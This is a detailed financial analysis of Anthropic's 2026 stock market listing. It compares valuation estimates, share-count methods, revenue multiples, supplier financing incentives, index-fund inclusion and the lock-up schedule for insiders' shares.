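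Chan Ahn, writing on the trading platform Webull, applies the same method to a $2tn valuation. With the same margin, multiple and 10% return, Ahn calculates that Anthropic would need about $725bn of revenue in 2036. The formula gives $830bn over ten years, so Ahn probably counted fewer than nine years.

The formula leaves out new share issues and Anthropic's cash. If the company issues 3% more shares each year to pay staff or raise money, today's shareholders will own a smaller part of the 2036 profit, and the revenue needed to give them the same return rises to about $837bn. Anthropic had $131bn in cash in mid-2026 and raised more than $100bn in the listing. Subtracting this cash from the $1.5tn valuation would lower the revenue needed by about 16%, but the company has already promised its suppliers several times as much cash.

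Gerut did a quicker calculation that ignores the future. At the Nasdaq 100's average multiples, a $2tn company earns $59bn to $79bn a year, and a $1.5tn company earns $44bn to $60bn. Anthropic had a small operating loss in the third quarter, so investors are paying for future profits, and each year they wait raises the profit they need by 10%.

### One price, two share counts

Anthropic set its price range at $70 to $78 a share on 10 November. *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (The Straits Times, 2026) put the company's value at up to $1.02tn, while *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) put it at $1.4tn using the same filing and price. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found valuations from $968bn to $1.405tn in that day's headlines and concluded that the filing supports all of them.

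The two valuations differ in how many shares they count. The basic valuation counts only existing shares, while the fully diluted one also counts shares that options, notes and staff awards may create. At $78 a share, the valuations imply about 13.1bn basic shares and 18.0bn fully diluted ones.

In *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO, $1.4 Trillion*, the former Goldman Sachs analyst Michael Parekh (2026) attributes the gap to stock options and restricted stock. Amazon's convertible notes may explain more than a third of it, since they represent about 1.84bn shares.

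The fully diluted figure is better for judging what Anthropic has to earn, because the extra holders will share in the profit. A profit of $156bn comes to $11.90 a share on the basic count but only $8.70 on the fully diluted one. The fully diluted value is a little too high, since staff have to pay to exercise their options, and Anthropic keeps that money.

Mixing basic and fully diluted share counts can make Anthropic's value appear almost unchanged. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) multiplied the June price of $58.90 by 16.94bn fully diluted shares and got $998bn, close to the official $965bn valuation of the spring round. That is also close to November's $1.02tn, which uses the basic share count, even though the price per share had risen by 32% to $78, the top of the range.

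The $1.5tn valuation that NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports at the final price of $83 is also fully diluted. Confusion over the valuation continued after trading began. At the first day's closing price, The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at $1.75tn, while the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) put it at $1.28tn.

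### 435 times revenue, or 22 times

Green's first comment compared a possible $2tn valuation with 2025 revenue of $4.6bn, a ratio of about 435. The listing valuation of $1.5tn is about 22 times third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Most of the drop in the ratio comes from revenue, which was running at almost 15 times its 2025 level, and only a small part comes from the lower valuation.

The ratio of 435 does not reflect that growth. By the third quarter, Anthropic was taking in $4.6bn about every 25 days. The ratio also uses a price that Anthropic did not set.

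The ratio of 22 looks more moderate partly because it is based on Anthropic's best quarter, as if that quarter were typical. Over the four quarters to September, Anthropic's revenue was between $33bn and $37bn, so a valuation of $1.5tn was 41 to 45 times the year's actual revenue. Deducting the cloud providers' fees from revenue would raise the ratio of 22 to about 24.

A revenue multiple also does not account for costs. In R&D World's comparison of record listings, Saudi Aramco sold shares at 4.8 times revenue and Alibaba at 19.8 times. Aramco kept 31 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, so its price was about 15 times earnings. Alibaba kept 44 cents, so its price was about 45 times earnings. SpaceX listed at 94.8 times revenue while losing money. Anthropic's multiple is close to Alibaba's, but Anthropic does not yet have Alibaba's profit.

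Investors also compare companies' valuations with their expected revenue. A Reuters story carried by Euronext named Palantir, Cloudflare and SpaceX as possible reference points for Anthropic. Palantir traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue and the other two at 41.6 times. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matches its October rate, a $1.5tn valuation would be about 28 times its 2026 revenue, a lower multiple than any of the three.

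The comparison is reliable only if the other companies are reasonably priced, and Palantir is one of the most expensive stocks on Wall Street. SpaceX is an especially awkward choice because much of its AI revenue is rent from Anthropic. Using SpaceX's share price to value Anthropic therefore counts some of Anthropic's own spending toward its valuation.

Bankers also looked further ahead. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026) reported that Anthropic projected $190bn to $200bn of revenue in 2028. A $1.5tn valuation would be less than eight times that revenue, or about 31 times profit at a 25% margin. But the projection is Anthropic's own, and revenue would have to almost double in both 2027 and 2028 to reach it.

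### What the published estimates assume

Estimates of Anthropic's value range from $144bn, in New Constructs' *Anthropic Is The Most Ridiculous IPO of 2026* (2026), to about $2.7tn. In June, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) examined what would justify the $965bn valuation. Aswath Damodaran, a New York University professor known for his work on valuation, published an estimate two days after the public filing.

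Canaccord set a share-price target of $135, and Needham set one of $150. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports the Needham target and an average target of about $116 across five "buy" ratings. In the table, the two brokers' targets are multiplied by 18.0bn shares to give company valuations, and New Constructs' revenue figures are derived from its growth rates and margins.

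| Estimate | Value | Revenue assumed |
|---|---|---|
| New Constructs, lowest case | $144bn | About $445bn in 2035 |
| New Constructs, middle case | $1.1tn | About $1.2tn in 2035 |
| PitchBook, base case | $550bn to $875bn | $250bn to $350bn in 2030 |
| PitchBook, bull case | $1.15tn to $1.65tn | $400bn to $500bn in 2030 |
| Damodaran | $1.48tn | About $1tn in 2036 |
| Canaccord, $135 a share | About $2.4tn | Not stated |
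| Needham, $150 a share | About $2.7tn | Not stated |

Most of these forecasters have something to sell. New Constructs sells stock research, and a dramatic warning is good publicity. PitchBook, which belongs to Morningstar, sells data on private companies. Brokers earn money when clients trade, and they often want banking work from the companies they cover. Needham had no role in the listing, so it doesn't have the most direct conflict of interest. Damodaran has the least obvious interest in a high or low figure.

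#### New Constructs

New Constructs works backward from a price to the profits it requires, much like the formula above but year by year. In one of the cases Dina summarizes, justifying a $2tn valuation would require Anthropic to reach an after-tax operating margin of 10% immediately and revenue of $3.6tn in 2035. The required revenue is that high largely because the margin is low. At a 25% margin, about $1.4tn of revenue would produce the same $358bn profit.

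The firm's lowest valuation is $144bn, which Green rounded to $150bn. It assumes that revenue grows by 20% a year from 2028 and the margin reaches 20%, so Anthropic earns $89bn in 2035. The valuation seems very low for such a profit, which would be worth about $940bn today at 25 times earnings and a 10% annual return.

New Constructs must therefore assume a much lower multiple, heavy investment along the way or large deductions for debt. Its report lists Anthropic's $518bn of spending commitments as liabilities, so it may have deducted them, though this is a guess. If it did, the estimate partly counts compute twice, as a cost that lowers the margin and again as a debt.

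New Constructs, which called WeWork the most ridiculous IPO of 2019 a few weeks before that company's listing collapsed, argues mainly that Anthropic has no pricing power because cheaper open models can do similar work. It cites an index of AI model prices that fell by more than half between late May and late August 2026. *The short seller’s argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants* (Chakravorti, 2026) also describes falling prices, putting the yearly decline at 30% to 50%.

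Falling prices reduce margins only if costs fall more slowly. Anthropic spent far less on compute per dollar of revenue in the third quarter than in 2025, even though prices were falling. But that spending rose per dollar of revenue between the second and third quarters, so the argument about pricing power is still unresolved.

#### PitchBook

Harrison Rolfes's analysis for PitchBook assumes that investors want a 12% annual return and that Anthropic's cash flow grows by only 3% a year after 2030. Investors would need the other 9% in cash each year, so they would pay about 11 times the next year's cash flow. If Anthropic generated $130bn of cash flow in 2030, it would be worth about $1.49tn then and about $945bn today, close to the $965bn valuation.

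Rolfes expects a company with gross margins of 40% to 50% to turn 30% to 35% of its revenue into free cash flow. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. On that basis, Anthropic would need $345bn to $450bn of revenue in 2030 to justify its $965bn valuation. By the same method, a $1.5tn valuation would require roughly $540bn to $700bn, or eight to ten times the third-quarter rate within four years.

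This is much more demanding than the 25% yearly growth in the first calculation, partly because Rolfes assumes growth drops to 3% immediately after 2030. A company whose revenue had just grown tenfold in four years would probably not slow down that suddenly, and investors would pay more than 11 times its cash flow. His method is a useful guard against optimism, but it probably undervalues a company still growing quickly in 2030.

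The $1.5tn valuation falls within Rolfes's bull case, which requires gross margins of at least 55%. He estimated the margin by subtracting all compute costs from revenue. It was 52% in the second quarter, just above the 40% to 50% range, and 42% in the third, near the bottom of it. He had called the third quarter the real test because SpaceX's introductory discount would have ended by then.

His measure treats the cost of research as a cost of serving customers. On Kahn's figure of $2.4bn for serving customers in the first half, the gross margin would be about 85%. Anthropic could therefore report a margin far above Rolfes's threshold and still generate little cash if it has to keep spending heavily on new models.

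#### Damodaran and the limits of the method

金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) reports that Damodaran assumed an operating margin of about 27%, or about 20% after tax at a 25% rate. His estimates of 2036 revenue ranged from $200bn in the worst case to $1.5tn in the best. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), Damodaran invites readers to disagree with his assumptions and choose their own.

His central estimate is almost exactly the listing valuation, so a careful analyst with no shares to sell could find that price fair. But his worst case assumes only a fifth of the central case's revenue, which would make Anthropic worth about $300bn if the margin and multiple stayed the same.

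In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, the finance author Ludovic Phalippou (2026) doubts that such models can find a company's true value, because "the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics." FutureSearch's experience supports him. In April, it raised its median forecast of Anthropic's first-day value from $560bn to $643bn within about a week, after Anthropic announced faster revenue growth. The actual first-day value was $1.28tn, though FutureSearch had given only a one-in-ten chance that it would exceed $1.04tn.

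The models are more useful for ruling out combinations of assumptions. For example, an investor who expects a 10% margin and 20% yearly growth cannot consistently think that Anthropic is worth $1.5tn.

### How suppliers affect the margin

Google, Amazon and Microsoft own part of Anthropic and set much of the price of compute, its largest cost. Suppose compute takes 40 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2036. If suppliers raised their prices by 10%, Anthropic would lose another 4 cents per dollar, and its margin would fall from 25% to 21%, ignoring tax. The $1.5tn valuation would fall in proportion, by 16%, or $240bn.

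A supplier that owns shares in a customer usually still gains from charging that customer more. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic. If it charges Anthropic an extra $1bn, Amazon collects the full amount, while its share of Anthropic's lost profit is only about $150m.

Before a share sale, a supplier that owns part of Anthropic can instead have an incentive to charge it less. If Amazon cut Anthropic's bill by $1bn for a year, Anthropic's profit would rise by $1bn. Investors who thought the improvement was permanent might value the company at 25 times the extra profit, or $25bn more, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic would gain about $3.75bn on paper. The circular financing that critics describe could work this way without any supplier giving Anthropic money. It would fail if investors recognized that the discount was temporary.

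Nobody has shown that a supplier with a stake in Anthropic cut its prices to improve Anthropic's results. The known discount came from SpaceX, which has no disclosed stake and so had no investor's motive to improve those results. Rolfes noted that the discount coincided with Anthropic's first profitable quarter and its preparations for listing. Investors would need to see the prices in Amazon's and Google's contracts with Anthropic to rule out similar discounts.

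### Who priced the private rounds

The lead investor in a funding round normally negotiates the price, and others join at that price. Financial investors with no compute to sell led Anthropic's two large rounds of 2026. The investment firm Coatue co-led the $30bn Series G in February, according to the venture capital newsletter Newcomer. The research firm Sacra lists Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia as leaders of the $65bn Series H in May.

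The revenue in the next table is run-rate revenue, which is a recent period's sales projected over a full year. The two earlier figures come from PitchBook, and the October figure comes from Parekh.

| Sale | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series G, February 2026 | $380bn | $14bn | 27 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $965bn | $47bn | 21 |
| Listing, November 2026 | $1.5tn | $81bn | 19 |

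Anthropic's valuation almost quadrupled between February and November, but its revenue grew almost sixfold, so investors paid less for each dollar of revenue. They would probably have paid more if a feedback loop had been the main cause of the rising price. This doesn't rule out a loop, because suppliers helped provide the compute behind that revenue, and the February valuation may already have been too high relative to revenue.

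Most of the money in Series H came from investors that don't sell anything to Anthropic. Amazon put in $5bn. The round may also have included the $15bn of shares that Google and Amazon bought under their own agreements, which would bring the two suppliers' share of the round to $20bn, or 31%. That leaves $45bn to $60bn from other investors, minus anything that Microsoft, Nvidia or another supplier contributed. The split for Series G is less clear. If Microsoft and Nvidia had put in the full $15bn they pledged, suppliers would have provided half of that round.

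Financial investors have their own reasons to favor a high valuation. Coatue told prospective investors that Anthropic could be worth $1.995tn in 2030. That projection relied on a price of about 41 times the next year's profit of $48bn before interest, tax and depreciation. At 25 times that profit, Anthropic would be worth $1.2tn. Such funds may also own shares in Nvidia or Amazon, which benefit from Anthropic's spending.

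Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, agreed to buy $26bn of shares in a private sale alongside the listing. They provided about a quarter of the $107bn raised and paid the same $83 a share as everyone else. Their commitment may have encouraged other investors to pay more, since Anthropic announced it eight days before setting the final price.

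## What did the listing test, and what has the share price shown?

The listing showed that Anthropic can raise a very large sum without its suppliers. Investors paid $93.5bn for shares in the public offering, which did not depend on any supplier taking part. Most of the contracts behind the circular financing critique also became public, although important prices and conditions remain secret. Anthropic's shares now have a market price, but only a small part of them can trade, and the price has swung widely. The price is almost no help in estimating how much of the demand for compute is circular.

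### The price from 10 November to 3 December

In October, Green and others discussed a valuation of up to $2tn. Anthropic began more modestly on 10 November, offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced it was selling 980 million shares at $83, which raised $81.3bn.

The table multiplies each price by the 18.1 billion fully diluted shares that Cape Fear Advisors counted in the final prospectus. The opening price and the 20 November close come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The first day's close and the 23 November price come from Moadel's *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (2026). The last close comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026).

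| Date | Share price | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November, price range | $70 to $78 | $1.3tn to $1.4tn |
| 18 November, listing price | $83 | $1.5tn |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $2.0tn |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.8tn |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | $1.6tn |
| 23 November, afternoon | $85.58 | $1.6tn |
| 24 November | Below $83 | Below $1.5tn |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $2.2tn |

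AiSeek is only an aggregator, but its figure is 46% above the listing price, which is consistent with the rebound of more than 45% reported in 金融界's *Anthropic(ANT.US)将于本月获纳入纳指100，数十亿美元被动买盘蓄势待发* (2026). Judged by the share price, the $2tn valuation looked far too high in mid-November but too low by early December.

Much of the early fall had little to do with Anthropic's contracts. US indexes hit seven-month lows on Anthropic's first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next day, the Japanese investor SoftBank lost 14.5% in a global sell-off (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). Bloomberg also pointed to Apple's plans for its own AI agent.

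### Who put in the $119.5bn

Anthropic raised a total of $119.5bn, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). This was $38.2bn more than the original offering, and most of the extra money came from suppliers.

| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Original offering | 980.0m | $81.3bn |
| Extra shares that the banks had an option to buy | 147.0m | $12.2bn |
| Private sale to seven chip and cloud companies | 313.3m | $26.0bn |
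| Total | 1,440.3m | $119.5bn |

The seven companies paid $83 a share, the same price as the public, and provided 22% of the money. Google and Nvidia each put in $10bn, AMD $2.5bn, and Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron $1bn each. An arm of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, put in $500m. Micron and TSMC supply Anthropic indirectly, since their products go into the chips and servers it uses.

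Suppliers had promised most of this money earlier. Google was using its option to invest alongside the listing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reported that the purchase partly fulfills Google's existing commitments. Cape Fear Advisors infer that Nvidia was honoring its November 2025 pledge to invest up to $10bn. If they are right, the listing brought in only about $3.5bn of supplier money beyond what AMD, Google and Nvidia had already promised. Nvidia would also have paid little or none of its pledge before November 2026, so suppliers would have provided a smaller share of Anthropic's earlier funding than the headlines suggested.

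AMD's purchase is the most circular of the seven because a single contract covers both AMD's sales to Anthropic and its investment in Anthropic. In that contract, a hardware supply agreement made in July, AMD agreed to buy up to $5bn of Anthropic shares, and this purchase counts toward that amount. Anthropic owes Google an average of $16.5bn a year, so Google's $10bn would cover about seven months of payments.

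The suppliers' $26bn of shares had risen in value to $37.9bn by the 3 December close. Anthropic did not require the suppliers to sign a lock-up (an agreement not to sell for a set period). But the shares are unregistered, and US rules generally make buyers of such shares wait six months before reselling them to the public.

### Disclosure

One test of the listing was whether it would let outsiders see the contracts that critics were arguing about, and it largely did. In early October, outsiders had only a leaked total of $518bn. Six weeks later, anyone could read what Anthropic owed each of the big cloud providers, when it could leave its contract with SpaceX, and how Broadcom's notes worked.

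Outsiders can also use the filings to check how some of these relationships are changing. EconoTimes reports that sales through the cloud providers' marketplaces made up about 44% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48% in the same period of 2025. Anthropic was therefore relying slightly less on its suppliers to resell its products while buying more from them. Its minimum commitment to Microsoft, for example, rose from $44.9bn in the 2 November amendment to $47.2bn in the final prospectus.

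Anthropic still has not disclosed the details that critics most want, including Google's revenue targets, Amazon's capacity milestones and the prices it pays both companies for compute.

Suppliers' reports leave gaps too. The day before Anthropic set its price, Nvidia reported $20bn of commitments to buy shares in other companies. Cape Fear Advisors note that it did not explain whether this included the $10bn for Anthropic. Anthropic now has to publish accounts every quarter, which may close some of the gaps, but its suppliers can still decide that a contract with it is too small to mention.

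### Price

The price counts as independent evidence only if investors who sell nothing to Anthropic set it, and for the most part they probably did. The public offering brought in 78% of the money, and the seven suppliers had agreed to spend fixed amounts at whatever price the offering produced. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that institutions had ordered about $400bn of shares, nearly five times the original offering. Investors in a popular listing often order more shares than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order, so real demand was probably lower, though still clearly ample.

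Some suppliers still benefited from a high price. At $83 a share rather than the $74 midpoint of the range, Google's $10bn bought about 15 million fewer shares, but the 1.65 billion shares it already owned were worth about $15bn more. Nvidia had no such gain on a disclosed earlier stake, and would have received more shares for its money at a lower price.

Besides the roughly $630m in fees they shared with the other underwriters, three of the banks that sold the shares had another reason to want the listing to succeed. Morgan Stanley, which helped lead the offering, and Bank of America and Citi, which also worked on it, were among the four firms that announced the $63bn financing for Broadcom chips in October. More cash makes Anthropic less likely to default on its lease of that equipment. That incentive does not show that the banks misled anyone about the price.

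A bigger weakness is that few shares set the price. The public offering covered only about 8.4% of the company's 13.4 billion existing shares. On 3 December, the stock rose 8%, or about $9 a share, which added roughly $120bn to the value of all the shares, including billions that their holders were not allowed to sell. The price might have been quite different if every holder had been free to sell.

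Investors have also disagreed sharply from day to day. Those who bought at the opening on 19 November had lost 21% by the close on 20 November, while those who received shares at the listing price were still up 6%. Two weeks later, both groups had gained. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook said that with the shares at about 40 times the past year's sales, "the growth plan is largely priced in" (Reuters, *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026). The listing therefore met the price test on who set the price, but only partly on how reliable that price is.

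### Funding

Anthropic clearly passed the test of whether it could raise money without its suppliers. It received $91.6bn from the public offering before fees, while the seven co-founders received the other $2.0bn. The final prospectus made the suppliers' purchase conditional on the public offering, but the offering did not depend on their purchase. If all the suppliers had backed out, Anthropic would still have raised enough to cover the $70.7bn of contract payments due in the year to September 2027.

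The money also gives Anthropic more time if its growth stops. If revenue and other costs stayed at their third-quarter rates, its cash would have run out in 2029 without the listing. The public's $91.6bn moves that date to about the end of 2030. The suppliers' $26bn would add about five more months.

Raising so much in a falling market is better evidence than raising it in a boom would have been. But investors were worried about AI in general, while Anthropic's own revenue was still growing quickly. Anthropic has not yet tried to raise money from the public after a bad year of its own, when it would most need an alternative to Google's conditional funding or Broadcom's expensive notes.

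The listing also tested only Anthropic's ability to raise money by selling shares. Anthropic can do that on its own, but lenders who finance its chips have mostly wanted Broadcom's backing. Anthropic plans to lease much of its future computing capacity, so it may keep relying on suppliers for credit even if it never sells them another share.

Anthropic reached the listing with its suppliers' help, but it now has a source of money that none of them controls.

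### Why the share price cannot settle the argument

A share price combines all of investors' expectations about a company's future, so it cannot show the effect of any one of them. Investors could value Lumen, the fictional lab, at $100bn because they believe that all its customers are independent and expect moderate growth, or because they believe that a fifth of its sales depend on supplier money but expect the rest to grow much faster.

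The share price cannot show whether the critics are right. Their theory predicts a high price, so a high price does not refute it, and a fall could also result from a new competitor, higher interest rates or a wave of selling by staff.

In Anthropic's first weeks of trading, its shares rose from below $83 on 24 November to $121.04 on 3 December, a gain of more than 45%. Anthropic published no new quarterly results in those nine days, and nothing suggests that the proportion of its compute that suppliers paid for changed much, so the rise probably had another cause.

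Price movements are more informative when they follow news about suppliers' money, and the news on 23 November was close to that. Nvidia's board approved Jensen Huang's return as chief executive, and Moadel reported that CoreWeave rose 21% and Oracle, another large seller of cloud computing, rose 12%. Anthropic was trading about 3% below its previous close that afternoon.

If investors saw Anthropic and its suppliers as a single loop, good news about Nvidia should have lifted all of their shares. The divergence is therefore slight evidence against the idea that Anthropic's share price simply follows its suppliers' fortunes. Moadel observes that Oracle and CoreWeave sell compute while Anthropic rents it, so the same news can help them without helping Anthropic. He also points to Anthropic's governance and the many shares that would soon come onto the market.

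CoreWeave's value rose by a fifth when Nvidia, its main supplier, changed its chief executive. This can be read in the critics' favor, because it suggests that CoreWeave depends heavily on Nvidia. Nvidia had tightened its financing terms for neoclouds under Colette Kress, and investors may have expected Huang to loosen them. Anthropic had just raised more than $100bn and needed Nvidia's credit much less.

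One afternoon is limited evidence for all of this. Investors could have welcomed Huang back for reasons unrelated to financing, and Anthropic's shares were only in their third day of trading. The shares fell below the listing price on 24 November, as Moadel reported in a second article, but recovered all their losses within two weeks.

### Will savers carry the risk?

Green's warning that index funds would buy Anthropic without savers choosing it will come true on 21 December, when the company joins the Nasdaq-100. The index covers 100 of the largest nonfinancial companies listed on Nasdaq. More than 200 investment products, with combined assets of over $800bn, track it, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026).

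Nasdaq introduced a rule in 2026 that lets a very large new company join the Nasdaq-100 after as few as 15 trading days. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) notes that SpaceX had already joined under the same rules. Anthropic also qualified, but its date was so close to the index's annual December review that Nasdaq included it in that review instead. Index funds will therefore buy the shares before Anthropic has published its first annual results as a listed company. This supports Green's complaint that savers' money arrives without anyone judging the price.

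The amounts are small for each saver, however. *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the funds will buy $4.6bn of shares. Inquisitr gives about $6bn, and 金融界 reports that JPMorgan expects more than $12bn. These estimates imply that Anthropic will make up roughly 0.6% to 1.5% of the money in Nasdaq-100 funds. A saver with $10,000 in such a fund would own $60 to $150 of Anthropic shares and would lose $30 to $75 if their price halved.

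Funds that follow broader indexes hold much more pension money, so savers' exposure to Anthropic will grow if those indexes add it too. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expected American workplace pension plans to gain exposure over time. But savers in such funds already owned Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, whose profits depend partly on AI labs. If Anthropic failed, these savers would probably lose more on those companies than on Anthropic.

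People who chose to buy the shares face a larger risk. Anthropic did not report how many shares went to individuals at $83, but anyone who bought when trading opened paid a third more. Tejal Patel, who heads the SOC Investment Group, told Reuters that a decline after a prominent listing is normal but that nobody yet knew whether this one would be more volatile. According to Stan, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned Amodei in October that the listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system.

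#### Who has sold, and who can sell next

Green also claimed that any loss would spare the early backers because they had already sold, but they did not sell in the offering. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic had worked on a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering. Only the company and its seven co-founders ended up selling. The co-founders sold 23.6 million shares for $2.0bn, an average of about $280m each and 2% of the public offering. Google increased its stake.

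Staff may have sold much more. Up to 315 million shares held by current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders became eligible for sale on the first day of trading. They were worth about $31bn at that day's close. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but outsiders can't tell how many of those staff sold. Some early investors may also have sold privately before the listing.

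Many more shares will become available over the winter. The dates below come from MarketWatch's account of the lock-ups in the prospectus.

| Date | Shares that holders may start to sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315m |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303m |
| 5 January 2027 | 303m |
| 19 January 2027 | 353m |
| 2 February 2027 | 353m |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7bn |

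The number of shares that can trade will rise from 1.13 billion to about 2.75 billion by early February. In his MarketWatch analysis, Michael Kramer expected the extra supply to push the price down. The shares instead rose 37% between his article and 3 December, but most of the locked shares had not yet reached the market.

Insiders will be allowed to sell 303 million shares from 15 December, six days before index funds have to own the stock, so insiders will be able to sell to savers' funds when those funds must buy. The funds could absorb only part of these shares, which are worth about $37bn at the 3 December price. That is three times JPMorgan's estimate of index buying and eight times Bloomberg Intelligence's.

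Until those dates, early holders bear most of the loss from any fall in the share price. A $10 drop would cost holders of the shares sold in the public offering about $11bn and all other holders about $122bn. But Amazon's notes convert at about $3.37 a share, so it would still have a profit on them after a 90% fall from the December price, while someone who bought at $111.50 would lose most of the money they put in.
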